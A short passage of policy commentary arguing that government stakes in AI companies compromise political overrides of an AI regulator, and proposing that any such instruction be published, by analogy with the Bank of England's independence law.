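Government shares weaken the argument for letting elected politicians decide individual cases. A president who negotiated the OpenAI stake has an investment to defend as well as voters to represent when he considers an Anthropic model. Voters can hardly punish him for favouritism if they never learn why the regulator changed its decision.

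Letting ministers overrule the regulator, but only in public, would answer part of the objection. The 1998 law that made the Bank of England independent lets the Treasury give it instructions on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but the Treasury has to put the order before Parliament. It has never used the power. A minister could have a similar power over an AI regulator if he had to publish the instruction, the reasons for it and the size of the government's shareholding. Congress could try to impose the same requirement on a president, although he might argue that it interferes with his control over his own officials.
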